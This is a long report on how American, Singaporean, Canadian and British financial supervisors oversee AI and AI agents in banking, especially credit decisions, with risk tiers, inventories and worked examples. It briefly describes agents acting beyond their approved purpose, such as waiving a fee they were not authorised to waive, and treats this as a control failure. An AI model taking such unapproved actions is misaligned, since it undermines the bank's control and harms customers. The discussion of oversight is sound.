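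The article cites a count by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, in which American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps in cover. The percentage is weak evidence about banks because it starts from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, when there must have been few such cases.

The objection itself is stronger, because after April a large bank had detailed federal advice on testing a model that predicts defaults but nothing equivalent on an agent that moves customers' money. The exclusion still had a reasonable basis, because some established tests fit generative and agentic systems poorly. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its vendor can replace it overnight, so testing it once before launch shows less than it would for a decision-tree model. But much of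 the guidance does not depend on technique. A bank can still write down what an agent is for, have independent staff challenge it and monitor the results.

In its April bulletin, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which the guidance excludes. Such a request invites banks and the public to comment before an agency decides what to do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), published on November 16, reviews what regulators had done since April and does not mention the request. That suggests the agencies had not issued it by then, though a law firm's summary can leave things out.

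In May, Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) took an OCC report on AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks as a sign that guidance would follow. On October 13, Reuters reported that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC were questioning banks of all sizes about their use of advanced AI (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

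According to two of Reuters' unnamed sources, the agencies asked what limits banks placed on AI agents, how they monitored and approved the agents' actions, and whether they could audit an agent's decisions. They also asked how banks stopped agents from exceeding their authority, whether people still took part in key decisions, and how a bank would shut down an autonomous system. Other questions were about Chinese-developed models and the use of agents to defend against cyberattacks. The sources said the agencies were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. All three agencies declined to comment.

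### What the OCC calls "super intelligence"

Three weeks later the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for its examiners. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The OCC took the term from an executive order of autumn 2026 and uses it for whatever federal law previously called artificial intelligence, along with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of that technology. Examiners can inspect only the technology itself, so in practice the term means AI.

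That statutory definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, which could cover a scorecard. In a footnote, the OCC narrows the scope by describing the framework as "more applicable" to generative and agentic AI, because the April principles apply to other models. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) concludes that the framework does not target traditional models. But the OCC's wording does not exclude them, and an examiner could still use the framework to question a bank about a tree model that refuses loans automatically.

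The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups under six pillars. Human control and cybersecurity each come under two pillars.

| Pillar | What the examiner looks at | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the bank allows the system to do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
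| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human control, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep operating | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls work | Testing, documentation, outside suppliers, internal audit |

Most of these components are familiar subjects in bank examinations, but the one on purpose is more distinctive. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) reports that the OCC suggests banks state an agent's limits in testable terms, including which actions need a person's approval. Anything the agent does outside its approved purpose may count as a control failure, even if the result was reasonable. For example, if a bank lets an agent answer questions about balances and the agent also waives a late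 fee, the waiver may have been fair, but the agent was able to do something the bank had not approved.

The OCC also recognises that an agent can cause harm without any technical fault. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists safeguards such as rate limits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that suspend the agent. Like the limits on trading algorithms, these work even if nobody understands the system. An agent limited to 20 refunds a day of at most $100 each cannot give away more than $2,000 a day.

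The framework is clearer on adaptation than the April guidance. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how fast a system changes and whether it relies on "continuously updated models". Steptoe reports the OCC's view that testing a system at a single point in time may be insufficient if model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications change its behaviour. The same concern applies to a tree model that retrains itself every night, but the advice on changing systems appears in the document written mainly for generative and agentic AI.

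### One credit agent in four risk tiers

The OCC suggests classifying a system's risk by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank transfers to it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The April guidance would probably not treat the simple agent as a model.

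Steptoe lists seven factors used in the classification: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (whether the bank built the system or relies on a supplier). Crowell & Moring reproduces the four tiers and the OCC's examples.

| Tier | Typical profile | Some of the OCC's examples |
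|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with some or full autonomy; hard to reverse; high impact | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions |
| 2, high | Acts directly or strongly influences decisions; a human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; a human must be in the loop; reversible; limited data sensitivity | Summarising documents for credit memos |
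| 4, low | No access to customer or financial data; no direct action | Answering employees' general questions |

Suppose a bank has an agent for personal loans and at first uses it only to answer loan officers' questions about lending policy. The agent has no customer data and takes no action, so it belongs in tier 4. The bank then lets it summarise an applicant's payslips and bank statements for the credit file, while an officer reads the file and makes the decision. This use closely matches the OCC's example for tier 3, although payslips are more sensitive than the data in that tier's profile.

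Next, the agent recommends approval or refusal and drafts the letter, and an officer approves or rejects each recommendation. The OCC's example of AI-assisted underwriting puts this in tier 2. The profile fits less neatly, because an officer who approves each decision is in the loop rather than on it. But a recommendation to refuse still carries heavy weight in a decision that matters to the applicant, so tier 2 is the better choice.

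Finally, the bank lets the agent decide within seconds and send the refusal or pay out the loan, while an officer watches a dashboard and can stop it. This is a real-time credit decision, which is in tier 1. The bank can reconsider a refusal, but the applicant may already have lost the car or flat they wanted, and money is hard to recover once the bank has paid it out. The agent has risen three tiers because the bank gave it more data and authority, though the language model inside it hasn't changed.

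In these tiers, explainability means that the bank can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties such as refusal notices, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). If the agent takes its risk estimate from a tree model, the bank can compute Shapley values for that model, though these have their own problems. The April guidance also covers the tree model. If the agent reads the bank statements and estimates the risk itself, there is no tree model to analyze, and the agent's explanation may be fluent without giving the real reason.

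The tier 2 version also depends on what the officer does. An officer who approves 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, while officers at the Chinese lender spent about half an hour talking to each applicant. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject or change the agent's output, according to National Law Review. If officers approve almost everything, the bank is in effect running the tier 1 version while classifying it as tier 2. An examiner could detect this by checking the approval records, or by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the officers reject.

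In tier 1, the officer can only check a sample of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent decides 500 applications a day and gets ten (2%) wrong. If the officer checks 50 at random, they will find one wrong decision a day on average, and none on about a third of days. That is enough to estimate the error rate over a month but not to protect individual applicants. To protect them, a bank has to give the agent fewer decisions to make, for example by letting the agent approve only clear cases and sending all refusals to an officer.

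### The weight of a framework without expectations

The OCC's framework prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Two examiners could therefore place the same agent in different tiers, but this is less of a problem than it would be under a law such as the AI Act, where a system's class determines its provider's duties.

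The framework also creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess their own systems with it. Mayer Brown point out that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept, but one of the governance suggestions that Morrison Foerster summarise is that the board may set one.

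Banks have reason to read the framework anyway, because it contains the questions that examiners are likely to ask. Jones Day expects examiners to refer to it in coming examinations. A bank without records of what its AI credit agent did would have trouble answering examiners' questions, so Crowell & Moring advises keeping records of approvals and interventions. An examiner could raise a concern about the agent in that case, but would need to find a violation of law or a material financial risk to issue a matter requiring attention (MRA).

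The framework's form suits a technology that changes quickly. The OCC calls the framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly, but it can also drop the framework as easily as the CFPB dropped its circulars.

Coverage is uneven in the meantime. The OCC supervises national banks and federal savings associations, and according to Mayer Brown it was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI. State-chartered banks are supervised by their state and by either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors published its own AI framework for state examiners in September 2026. Examiners could therefore ask different questions about the same credit agent at a national bank and at a state bank, even though both banks owe a refused applicant the same notice.

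## Singapore: guidelines for all AI, scaled by risk

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on October 7, 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative and agentic AI, which the American agencies left out of their guidance. MAS expects firms to assess how much harm each use of AI could do and to set controls in proportion, so that harmless tools need little attention.

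Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS generally considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. The guidelines therefore carry more weight than the American guidance of April 2026, under which a departure alone brings no criticism.

MAS published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, as Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* recounts, and reviewed the use of AI at major banks in 2024. Banks were then using generative AI mainly to help staff with tasks such as coding and summarising, and were not focusing on tools that dealt directly with customers, according to MAS's *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024). MAS released the draft guidelines on November 13, 2025, and took comments until January 31, 2026. It announced in *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines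 For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025) that the guidelines would also cover AI agents.

### What counts as AI

In the draft, MAS defined AI as models or systems that learn or infer from inputs to generate outputs such as predictions, summaries or decisions. These systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", according to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*. The definition excludes purely rule-based tools, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

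Singapore's definition of AI covers a system if it learns or infers. The system's autonomy and adaptiveness can vary and may be close to zero, so the definition, like the EU's, covers fixed models as well as adaptive ones.

A scorecard built with logistic regression probably also counts as AI, because its points come from past data. This classification matters less than under the AI Act, because MAS expects a lender that counts its scorecard as AI to list it and rate its risk, and the rating determines how much more the lender should do.

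Listing uses of AI also takes staff time. Under the draft, a firm's inventory would record details such as each system's purpose, model type, data, dependencies, risk rating and validation status. If a bank had 2,000 uses of AI and each entry took three hours, the inventory would take 6,000 hours, or the work of three or four people for a year, not counting any testing. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association of about 150 financial firms in Asia, warned MAS that such a register could discourage firms from adopting AI, and asked for a shorter entry for low-risk uses.

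### Impact, complexity and reliance

Under the draft, firms would rate each use of AI on three dimensions. Impact is the harm that poor performance could do to the firm, its customers or others. Complexity is how intricate or novel the technology is. Reliance is how far the firm depends on the output, including how much the system may do without a person. Firms would rate the risk twice, before and after taking their controls into account.

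Autonomy therefore raises a system's rating through reliance. Adaptation has no dimension of its own, though a firm could reasonably count it as complexity.

ASIFMA objected to the use of complexity as a dimension of risk. Most of its members thought it a poor guide to harm, because a simple model can seriously harm customers while a complex internal tool may do hardly any damage. It also complained that MAS had classed all AI agents as complex, which made the dimension less useful for telling them apart. A hypothetical scoring system, in which a firm gives each use 1 to 3 points on each dimension and adds them up, shows the difficulty.

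| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that summarises internal meeting notes | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Language model that runs the staff IT helpdesk alone | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ten-line scorecard that refuses loans automatically | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

The helpdesk and the scorecard get the same total, although a helpdesk error can leave an employee without a printer and a scorecard error can wrongly deny someone a loan. If the firm multiplies impact by reliance instead, the three uses score 1, 3 and 9. Complexity is still useful for deciding how to test a system. If the lender replaced the scorecard with 500 decision trees, the impact and reliance would stay the same, but the validators would need different tests. ASIFMA accepted this secondary role for complexity.

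MAS seems to have moved in that direction. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) gives two examples of what firms should consider under the final guidelines: the consequences of poor performance and the autonomy a firm has granted, which correspond to impact and reliance.

### A tool that summarises meetings

The draft distinguished firms mainly by whether they used AI as an integrated part of their business processes. Those that did were to manage it comprehensively, while the rest needed only basic policies. ASIFMA pointed out that a firm can build simple automation into a process without much risk, and that MAS had not explained why it excluded tools such as those that summarise research papers.

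Under the final guidelines, basic policies are enough if poor performance by the AI is unlikely to have a material adverse effect on the firm, its customers or other stakeholders. MAS's examples include summarising internal meeting notes, proofreading emails and designing marketing materials. A bank whose staff use a language model to summarise meetings could meet this expectation with a rule against entering confidential or client information. The summaries might still be wrong, but people who attended the meeting can correct them.

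Suppose the bank then uses the same tool to summarise phone calls with loan applicants, and an officer decides whether to lend based on the summary. If the tool leaves out that an applicant has just paid off a debt, the officer may refuse the loan. Basic policies are no longer enough for this use, even though the language model and the software have not changed.

The marketing example is less obvious because customers see the result. ASIFMA had suggested treating tools that can generate client-facing content as part of the business process, but it also argued in the same letter that being client-facing should not be decisive. A leaflet with the wrong interest rate could mislead thousands of people. MAS's example is reasonable if an employee checks the leaflet before the bank prints it, but much less so if the tool publishes it automatically.

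### A model that decides on credit

MAS expects much stricter controls on AI that makes credit decisions, and identifies lending and insurance underwriting as areas where bias could unfairly deny people services. ASIFMA had asked which personal attributes counted as protected in Singapore and how firms should treat proxies for them, both of which a lender needs to know before it can test for bias.

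On explainability, ASIFMA wanted MAS to sometimes accept checks on outputs, such as back-testing, which compares past predictions with what happened. Such checks can show a validator that a model estimates risk well on average. They do not tell an applicant why the lender refused her, so they cannot be the only form of explanation for a credit model. ASIFMA also asked MAS to clarify what firms must tell customers and how customers should be able to seek redress.

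Human oversight has to include a way to stop the model. ASIFMA asked when MAS would expect a "kill switch" that disables a system at once, and when a firm could use something milder, such as limiting how many actions the system takes or sending its work elsewhere. Sending the work elsewhere is probably better for a lender, because switching off its model without a substitute would make every applicant wait. If the lender sends applications to an older scorecard that its validators have kept up to date, it can go on lending while they investigate.

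The draft also called for reproducible results. ASIFMA considered this unrealistic, particularly for reinforcement learning and continuously updated models, and proposed that firms use auditable methods. The objection is sound for training, because the same data can produce a different model each time, as Lin and Wang's 100 credit models showed. Repeating a single decision is much easier, as long as the lender has kept the applicant's data and the model version used.

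Monitoring and change management matter most when the lender retrains its model. ASIFMA asked MAS to confirm that independent reviewers could rely on performance results instead of periodically revalidating the model. This would leave a long gap between checks on a credit model, because loan results arrive so late. The lender would need to test each new version before using it, or at least each one that changes many decisions.

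### AI that someone else runs

Firms remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver even if a third party develops, operates or provides it. They should get adequate assurances from the vendor, judge whether the system suits its purpose, and add their own controls where the assurances fall short, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* (2026). If a firm still cannot bring the risk within its own limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the system, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026).

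ASIFMA wanted to narrow this part of the draft more than any other. Most member firms wanted it to apply only to AI that a firm buys, not to AI that suppliers use in their own work. A bank may have hundreds of suppliers, and most of them will soon use AI somewhere. ASIFMA also reported that vendors often changed their AI products without telling customers, and argued that whoever is best placed to manage a risk should be responsible for it.

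MAS supervises the bank, which chose the supplier and can leave, although the supplier may well be better placed to fix its model. The bank can also check much of the model's behavior from outside. For instance, it can send the model the same 500 invented loan applications every week and compare the answers, which would reveal many unannounced changes. A small firm that depends on a large vendor is in a weaker position because it cannot negotiate better terms or easily find a replacement.

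### What changed after the consultation

The table compares some of ASIFMA's requests with the final guidelines. Other respondents raised several of the same points, so ASIFMA's letter may not have been what persuaded MAS.

| ASIFMA's request | Final guidelines |
|---|---|
| No new AI committee where existing bodies can do the job | Granted, if those bodies provide adequate oversight and coordination |
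| Lighter treatment of low-risk tools | Basic policies are enough where material harm is unlikely |
| A longer or phased start, instead of 12 months for everything | Two start dates, after 12 and 24 months |
| Third-party duties only for AI that the firm buys | Firms remain accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver |
| More guidance on systems made of several agents | Left to a consultation in 2027 |

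From October 7, 2027, MAS expects firms to have clear board responsibility for AI, an inventory of their AI and a way of rating its risk. They have until October 7, 2028, to set up controls on individual systems and third-party AI, and the staff and technology these need. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* describes both sets of expectations as requirements that enter into force, but they remain guidelines.

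The order makes sense because a firm has to find and rate its systems before it can match controls to them. Under this order, a lender could rate its credit model as high-risk in October 2027 and have another year to meet the stricter expectations. The EU's duties for credit scoring are due to start in December 2027, ten months before Singapore's second date.

Firms also wanted checklists and templates, although some ASIFMA members feared that these would become rules in practice. By March 2026, an industry group had worked with MAS to produce a similar toolkit. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the group has 24 members, including the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, and that the toolkit's main handbook runs to 173 pages. Large firms wrote much of the toolkit for themselves, so it may suit a small insurer less well. ASIFMA had asked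 for separate templates for smaller firms.

### Is a "use case" too loose?

ASIFMA's complaint about vocabulary concerns the basis of the whole approach. MAS's draft defined a model as something that turns assumptions and data into outputs, a system as one or more models combined with other machine components, and a use case as the real-world context in which a firm applies them. ASIFMA objected that MAS then used the terms interchangeably, although risk comes from how a firm uses a model. ASIFMA also could not tell whether several agents running on one system needed separate entries in the inventory.

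Use cases are hard to count for the same reason. One person filling in the form could record "helping loan officers" as one use case, and another could record it as ten. People are more likely to agree on how many models a bank has, because a model has a file and a version number.

An inventory that listed only models, though, would hide differences in risk between their uses. A bank might use one tree-based model to refuse card applications, set credit limits and decide who gets a marketing email. It can validate the model once and rate the three uses separately, so the emails don't need the same controls as the refusals. When the bank retrains the model, the inventory should show that all three uses are affected. This approach answers most of ASIFMA's objection, provided the bank links its inventory entries for models, systems and uses.

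Scaling the guidelines by risk does not stop a bank from dividing one risky use into several that look harmless. A bank might list an agent that reads payslips, a second that estimates income and a third that drafts a recommendation, and rate each as low-risk because none of them makes the lending decision. Together they may largely determine whether someone gets a loan. Errors also build up along the chain. If five agents work in sequence, each gets 98% of applications right, and their mistakes are independent and never corrected, about 48 of every 500 applications will contain at least one error. The bank therefore has to rate the whole path from application to decision as well as the individual steps.

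### Why agents will get their own consultation

The final guidelines already cover agents, so a bank must include them in its inventory and rate their risk. In 2027 MAS will ask firms what additional guidance would be useful. ASIFMA had argued that the draft relied on assumptions from traditional machine learning, and asked how to monitor each agent and the outcome of a whole chain of agents.

MAS most likely waited because practice has changed so quickly. Its 2024 review found generative AI mostly helping staff. By mid-2026, DBS, OCBC and UOB were redesigning work such as taking on new clients and compliance around agents, according to The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work*. If MAS had written detailed expectations for agents in 2025, it might have had to rewrite them before they took effect.

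In the meantime, firms can consult an industry white paper that MAS presented on July 3, 2026. It describes checkpoints that verify and record what an agent proposes to do before it acts. One checks whether the agent is registered, and another determines which controls apply to the proposed action. Like the safeguards in the OCC's framework, these checks work even if nobody understands the agent. They would not catch an agent that refunds a permitted amount to the wrong customer unless the bank also checks who is owed money.

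### The Financial Stability Board and Canada

Other authorities have also chosen a broad scope. In October 2026, after a consultation that opened in June, the FSB settled on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which bind neither firms nor national supervisors. During the consultation, the FSB asked whether it had struck the right balance between the risks of all forms of AI and those of emerging ones. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates communications and media, answered more general questions by referring to its comments on AI agents (IMDA's *Response to Consultation*). Both Singapore authorities thus saw agents as the area where broad practices most needed detail.

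Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, instead treats AI as one kind of model. Under its Guideline E-23 on model risk management, completed in September 2025 and effective May 1, 2027, firms rate the risk of each model and manage it accordingly. A Canadian lender therefore does not have to decide whether its scorecard is AI to know that the guideline covers it.

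The Canadian definition of a model also includes methods based on judgement. A manager's own rule, such as refusing anyone with two missed payments, could therefore count as a model in Canada, while Singapore's draft excludes it as purely rule-based. Including such rules helps applicants, since a badly chosen rule can refuse as many good borrowers as a badly trained model.

E-23 fits agents less well, because an agent that can move customers' money may estimate everything correctly and still make a payment it should not have made. Ordinary accuracy tests do not cover that risk.

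## United Kingdom: examples of good practice instead of new AI rules

Britain's financial supervisors apply their existing rules to AI and explain how those rules fit it. Britain has no AI law like the EU's, and its supervisors have not issued AI guidelines like Singapore's. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, applies its general expectations for models to AI. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good practice in October 2026, nine months after a committee of MPs criticised it for doing too little.

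### Adaptivity and autonomy

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, described AI by two properties, adaptivity and autonomy, rather than giving it a legal definition. Adaptive systems learn from data, through training "once or continually", and can find patterns that people do not easily see, which makes the logic behind their outputs hard to explain. Autonomous systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. The government expected existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as fairness and accountability, to these systems, at first without new legislation.

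The government's sense of "adaptivity" includes models that learned from data but never change in use. A 500-tree model that a lender trains once and uses unchanged for three years therefore counts as adaptive. A scorecard built with logistic regression probably counts too, although anyone can follow its logic. A supervisor who used this test to find models that change after approval would pick out nearly every credit model. The EU's definition treats change in use separately, because a system must "infer" but only "may" adapt after deployment.

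Autonomy separates systems better than adaptivity does, but it comes in degrees, and the government set no threshold. It also relied on the two properties together. A manager's rule that automatically refuses anyone with two missed payments is autonomous but was not learned from data, so it falls outside the description.

### Whether finance needs its own definition

In October 2022 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms in a discussion paper, DP5/22, whether a definition of AI in their rulebooks would help. They summarised the 54 responses, which came from regulated firms, trade bodies and non-financial businesses, in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023).

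Most respondents did not want a definition of AI. They thought it would soon be out of date and would include systems that are not AI or miss some that are. They also warned that firms could design their systems to fall outside it. The AI Act has since given firms a reason to do this, since a lender may be able to take a scorecard out of the Act's scope by choosing its bands by hand. Respondents also thought a definition would conflict with the authorities' practice of applying the same rules whatever technology a firm uses.

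A minority replied that firms might apply the rules inconsistently without a definition of AI. Some respondents thought the need for a definition depended on whether the authorities wrote special rules for AI, because firms would then have to know which systems those rules covered. This last position is the most persuasive, because an authority needs a definition only when a legal duty depends on it.

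Respondents still wanted help with the existing rules. They suggested examples of best practice and "live" guidance that the authorities would update periodically. Several asked for clarity on explainability, human oversight and how to judge fairness. Most also wanted practical advice on the Senior Managers Regime, under which named executives are personally accountable for parts of a firm and must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. But most opposed adding a separate responsibility for AI, partly because one executive could hardly answer for every use of it in a firm.

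Firms and their trade bodies would have paid for any new rules, so it is not surprising that they preferred the existing ones. Their request for guidance is more persuasive, because guidance would also bring them closer scrutiny.

### How the PRA covers AI through its model rules

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023, and it took effect in May 2024. It applies to all types of models "regardless of technology", in the words of the PRA's summary, and covers machine learning only as one modelling technique among others. The PRA defines a model much as the American agencies did in 2011, but allows the output to be qualitative, so a language model that drafts a written assessment of a borrower may count. If a bank relies on complex fixed rules that are not models, the PRA expects it to consider applying the relevant parts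 of the statement to them.

Banks rate each model's materiality and complexity, and the ratings determine how strictly they validate and monitor it. Materiality can include the number of customers a model applies to. A scorecard for 30,000 small loans therefore looks more important in the UK than under the American guidance, which uses portfolio size as its example of exposure. The other factors still concern the bank, such as the possible effect on its solvency.

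The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) includes opacity in a model's complexity rating. It expects more model risk when people find a model hard to explain in non-technical terms or cannot easily anticipate its output from its inputs. For newer techniques, a bank may also consider interpretability, which the PRA defines as how easy it is to predict what the model will do. A bank could measure this by showing five loan officers the files of 20 applicants and asking them to predict each decision. With a scorecard, they should get all 20 right. If they get 13 right with a tree-based model, the bank can compare that score with those of other models, though no rule sets an acceptable score. After consulting, the PRA clarified that banks can choose the factors that determine complexity.

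The PRA covers adaptive models under its expectation on model changes. It originally had a separate expectation for models that recalibrate dynamically, meaning that they update their own parameters, but merged the two. According to KPMG's *PRA model risk management principles* (2023), it also clarified what it expects about the cumulative changes from such recalibrations.

Adding up a model's changes does not always show how far it has moved. Suppose a program re-estimates a scorecard every month, and the 35 points for a low card balance fall by one each time. No single month looks important, but after a year the line is worth 23 points, and some applicants near the pass mark get a different decision. If the points instead alternate between 35 and 34, the twelve changes still add up to 12, but the scorecard finishes where it began. As with drift, the bank should compare every month's version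 with a fixed reference. The points could fall to 23 and return to 35 between two annual reviews, and both reviews would miss the applicants refused in the meantime.

Despite its broad wording, the statement applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate capital with their own models. It excludes insurers, credit unions, the British branches of foreign banks, and lenders that use the standard weights, even one with two million customers. The PRA invites firms without that permission to use the principles if they find them helpful. For these firms, the FCA's view of AI matters most.

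### The MPs' criticism

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, opened an inquiry into AI in finance in February 2025. Contributors raised concerns about opaque decisions on credit and insurance, products tailored so closely that disadvantaged customers lose access to them, and misleading financial advice from chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on January 20, the committee concluded that the authorities were exposing consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened.

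Rather than an AI law, the Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to avoid blame when AI causes harm. It also asked for AI-specific stress tests. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) that firms welcomed the FCA's promise not to write AI rules but struggled to apply the existing ones to new situations.

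In March the FCA committed to sharing examples of good and poor practice, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). This was less than the comprehensive guidance the Committee had requested, because examples show what other firms did rather than what the Consumer Duty requires when a lender's model refuses an applicant.

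### The Mills Review: from operator to observer

The FCA had meanwhile commissioned a review of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official who was about to leave, chaired it, and 140 organisations and individuals sent written submissions. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes autonomy through five roles a person can have. The lending examples in the table are invented.

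| Person's role | What the AI does | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Works as a tool | Adds up the income on an applicant's payslips |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Builds the loan assessment with an officer |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | Suggests an amount, and the officer decides |
| Approver | Prepares an action for the person to authorise | Drafts a refusal that the officer releases |
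| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | Decides on applications while the officer monitors results |

In the usual terms, the first four roles are all "in the loop" and only the last is "on the loop", so the spectrum separates roles that the phrase "human in the loop" groups together. An officer who uses the AI as a consultant still has to reach a decision, while an approver receives a finished one, and finding a reason to object takes more effort than agreeing.

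The five roles measure only autonomy. A fixed scorecard and a model that retrains every night can both have an approver, but the approver of the second judges a different model each day. Mills notes that accountability becomes harder to trace when models change over time and firms rely on outside suppliers.

Mills nevertheless found the regulatory framework sound. Respondents asked for clarity about the current system rather than a different one, and no firm wanted to change how the Senior Managers Regime assigns responsibility. These are again mostly the opinions of firms that the regime covers. But he thought full autonomy unlikely to fit well within the current framework, and recommended that the FCA monitor the move towards it and adapt.

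Advice to individual firms cannot address some risks, such as many firms relying on the same model. Mills proposed that the FCA respond to these risks by using AI to detect problems across firms.

### Twenty case studies and no new requirements

On October 19, 2026, the FCA published *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, with 20 short case studies on consumers, governance and resilience. They cover machine learning, generative AI and agents, whether a firm builds the system, buys it or gets it as part of other software. The case studies create no new requirements. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the FCA intends to update them as the technology changes.

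In one case study, a firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the firm tested the new wording on a sample of consumers before using it, and they found it clearer. The FCA contrasts this with firms that assumed their AI's output was clear and never checked. Testing is better than assuming, but how clear people find a text is a weak measure of how much it helps them. In the FCA's own experiment on credit refusals, the explanation that most people thought sufficient led to the worst judgements. A lender copying this example should include some wrong decisions in its test and count how many people notice them.

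Another firm kept a live list of signs that a customer might be vulnerable, which its chatbot used to identify people who might need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This spares advisers routine conversations and lets them work where they are most useful, but they see only the customers the chatbot flags. Suppose 500 of 10,000 customers are vulnerable, and the chatbot flags 400 of them along with 300 others. The advisers can easily spot the 300 false alarms, but the 100 vulnerable customers it missed are among 9,300 whom nobody looks at. Because that is only about one in 93, the firm would have to read a random sample of several hundred ordinary conversations to estimate how many it is missing.

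The FCA also describes firms that started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and the controls the firms added later left gaps in accountability. A loan officer reviewing the model's decisions at such a firm might notice that it keeps refusing people with new jobs, but have no way to tell the people who could correct it.

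The FCA accepts that firms cannot always explain a complex system to customers in technical detail. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that customers should instead know when a firm uses AI, what the AI does, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. Firms also fall short if they explain how a model works but do not show that it produces good outcomes. An applicant could receive all this information and still not know why she was refused, which an American lender would have to tell her. British data-protection law separately gives people rights when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them.

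The FCA is also sceptical of human review. Adding a reviewer can create a false sense of comfort while the model's faults remain, and the review can become a box-ticking exercise. According to Mondaq (2026), if staff keep having to step in to protect customers from a model, the firm should consider changing the model or how it uses it. For example, if a model makes 1,000 errors a month and reviewers catch 80%, 200 errors reach customers. Halving the model's errors would cut that to 100 at the same catch rate, and reviewers would have fewer errors to catch.

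### How voluntary the examples are

Firms do not have to follow the examples, but they must follow the rules behind them. These include the FCA's Principles for Businesses, a short list of broad duties that apply to every firm it authorises. Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) explains that a firm could breach its duties to act with skill, care and diligence and to manage its affairs properly if it does not understand how its models make decisions or does not monitor their output.

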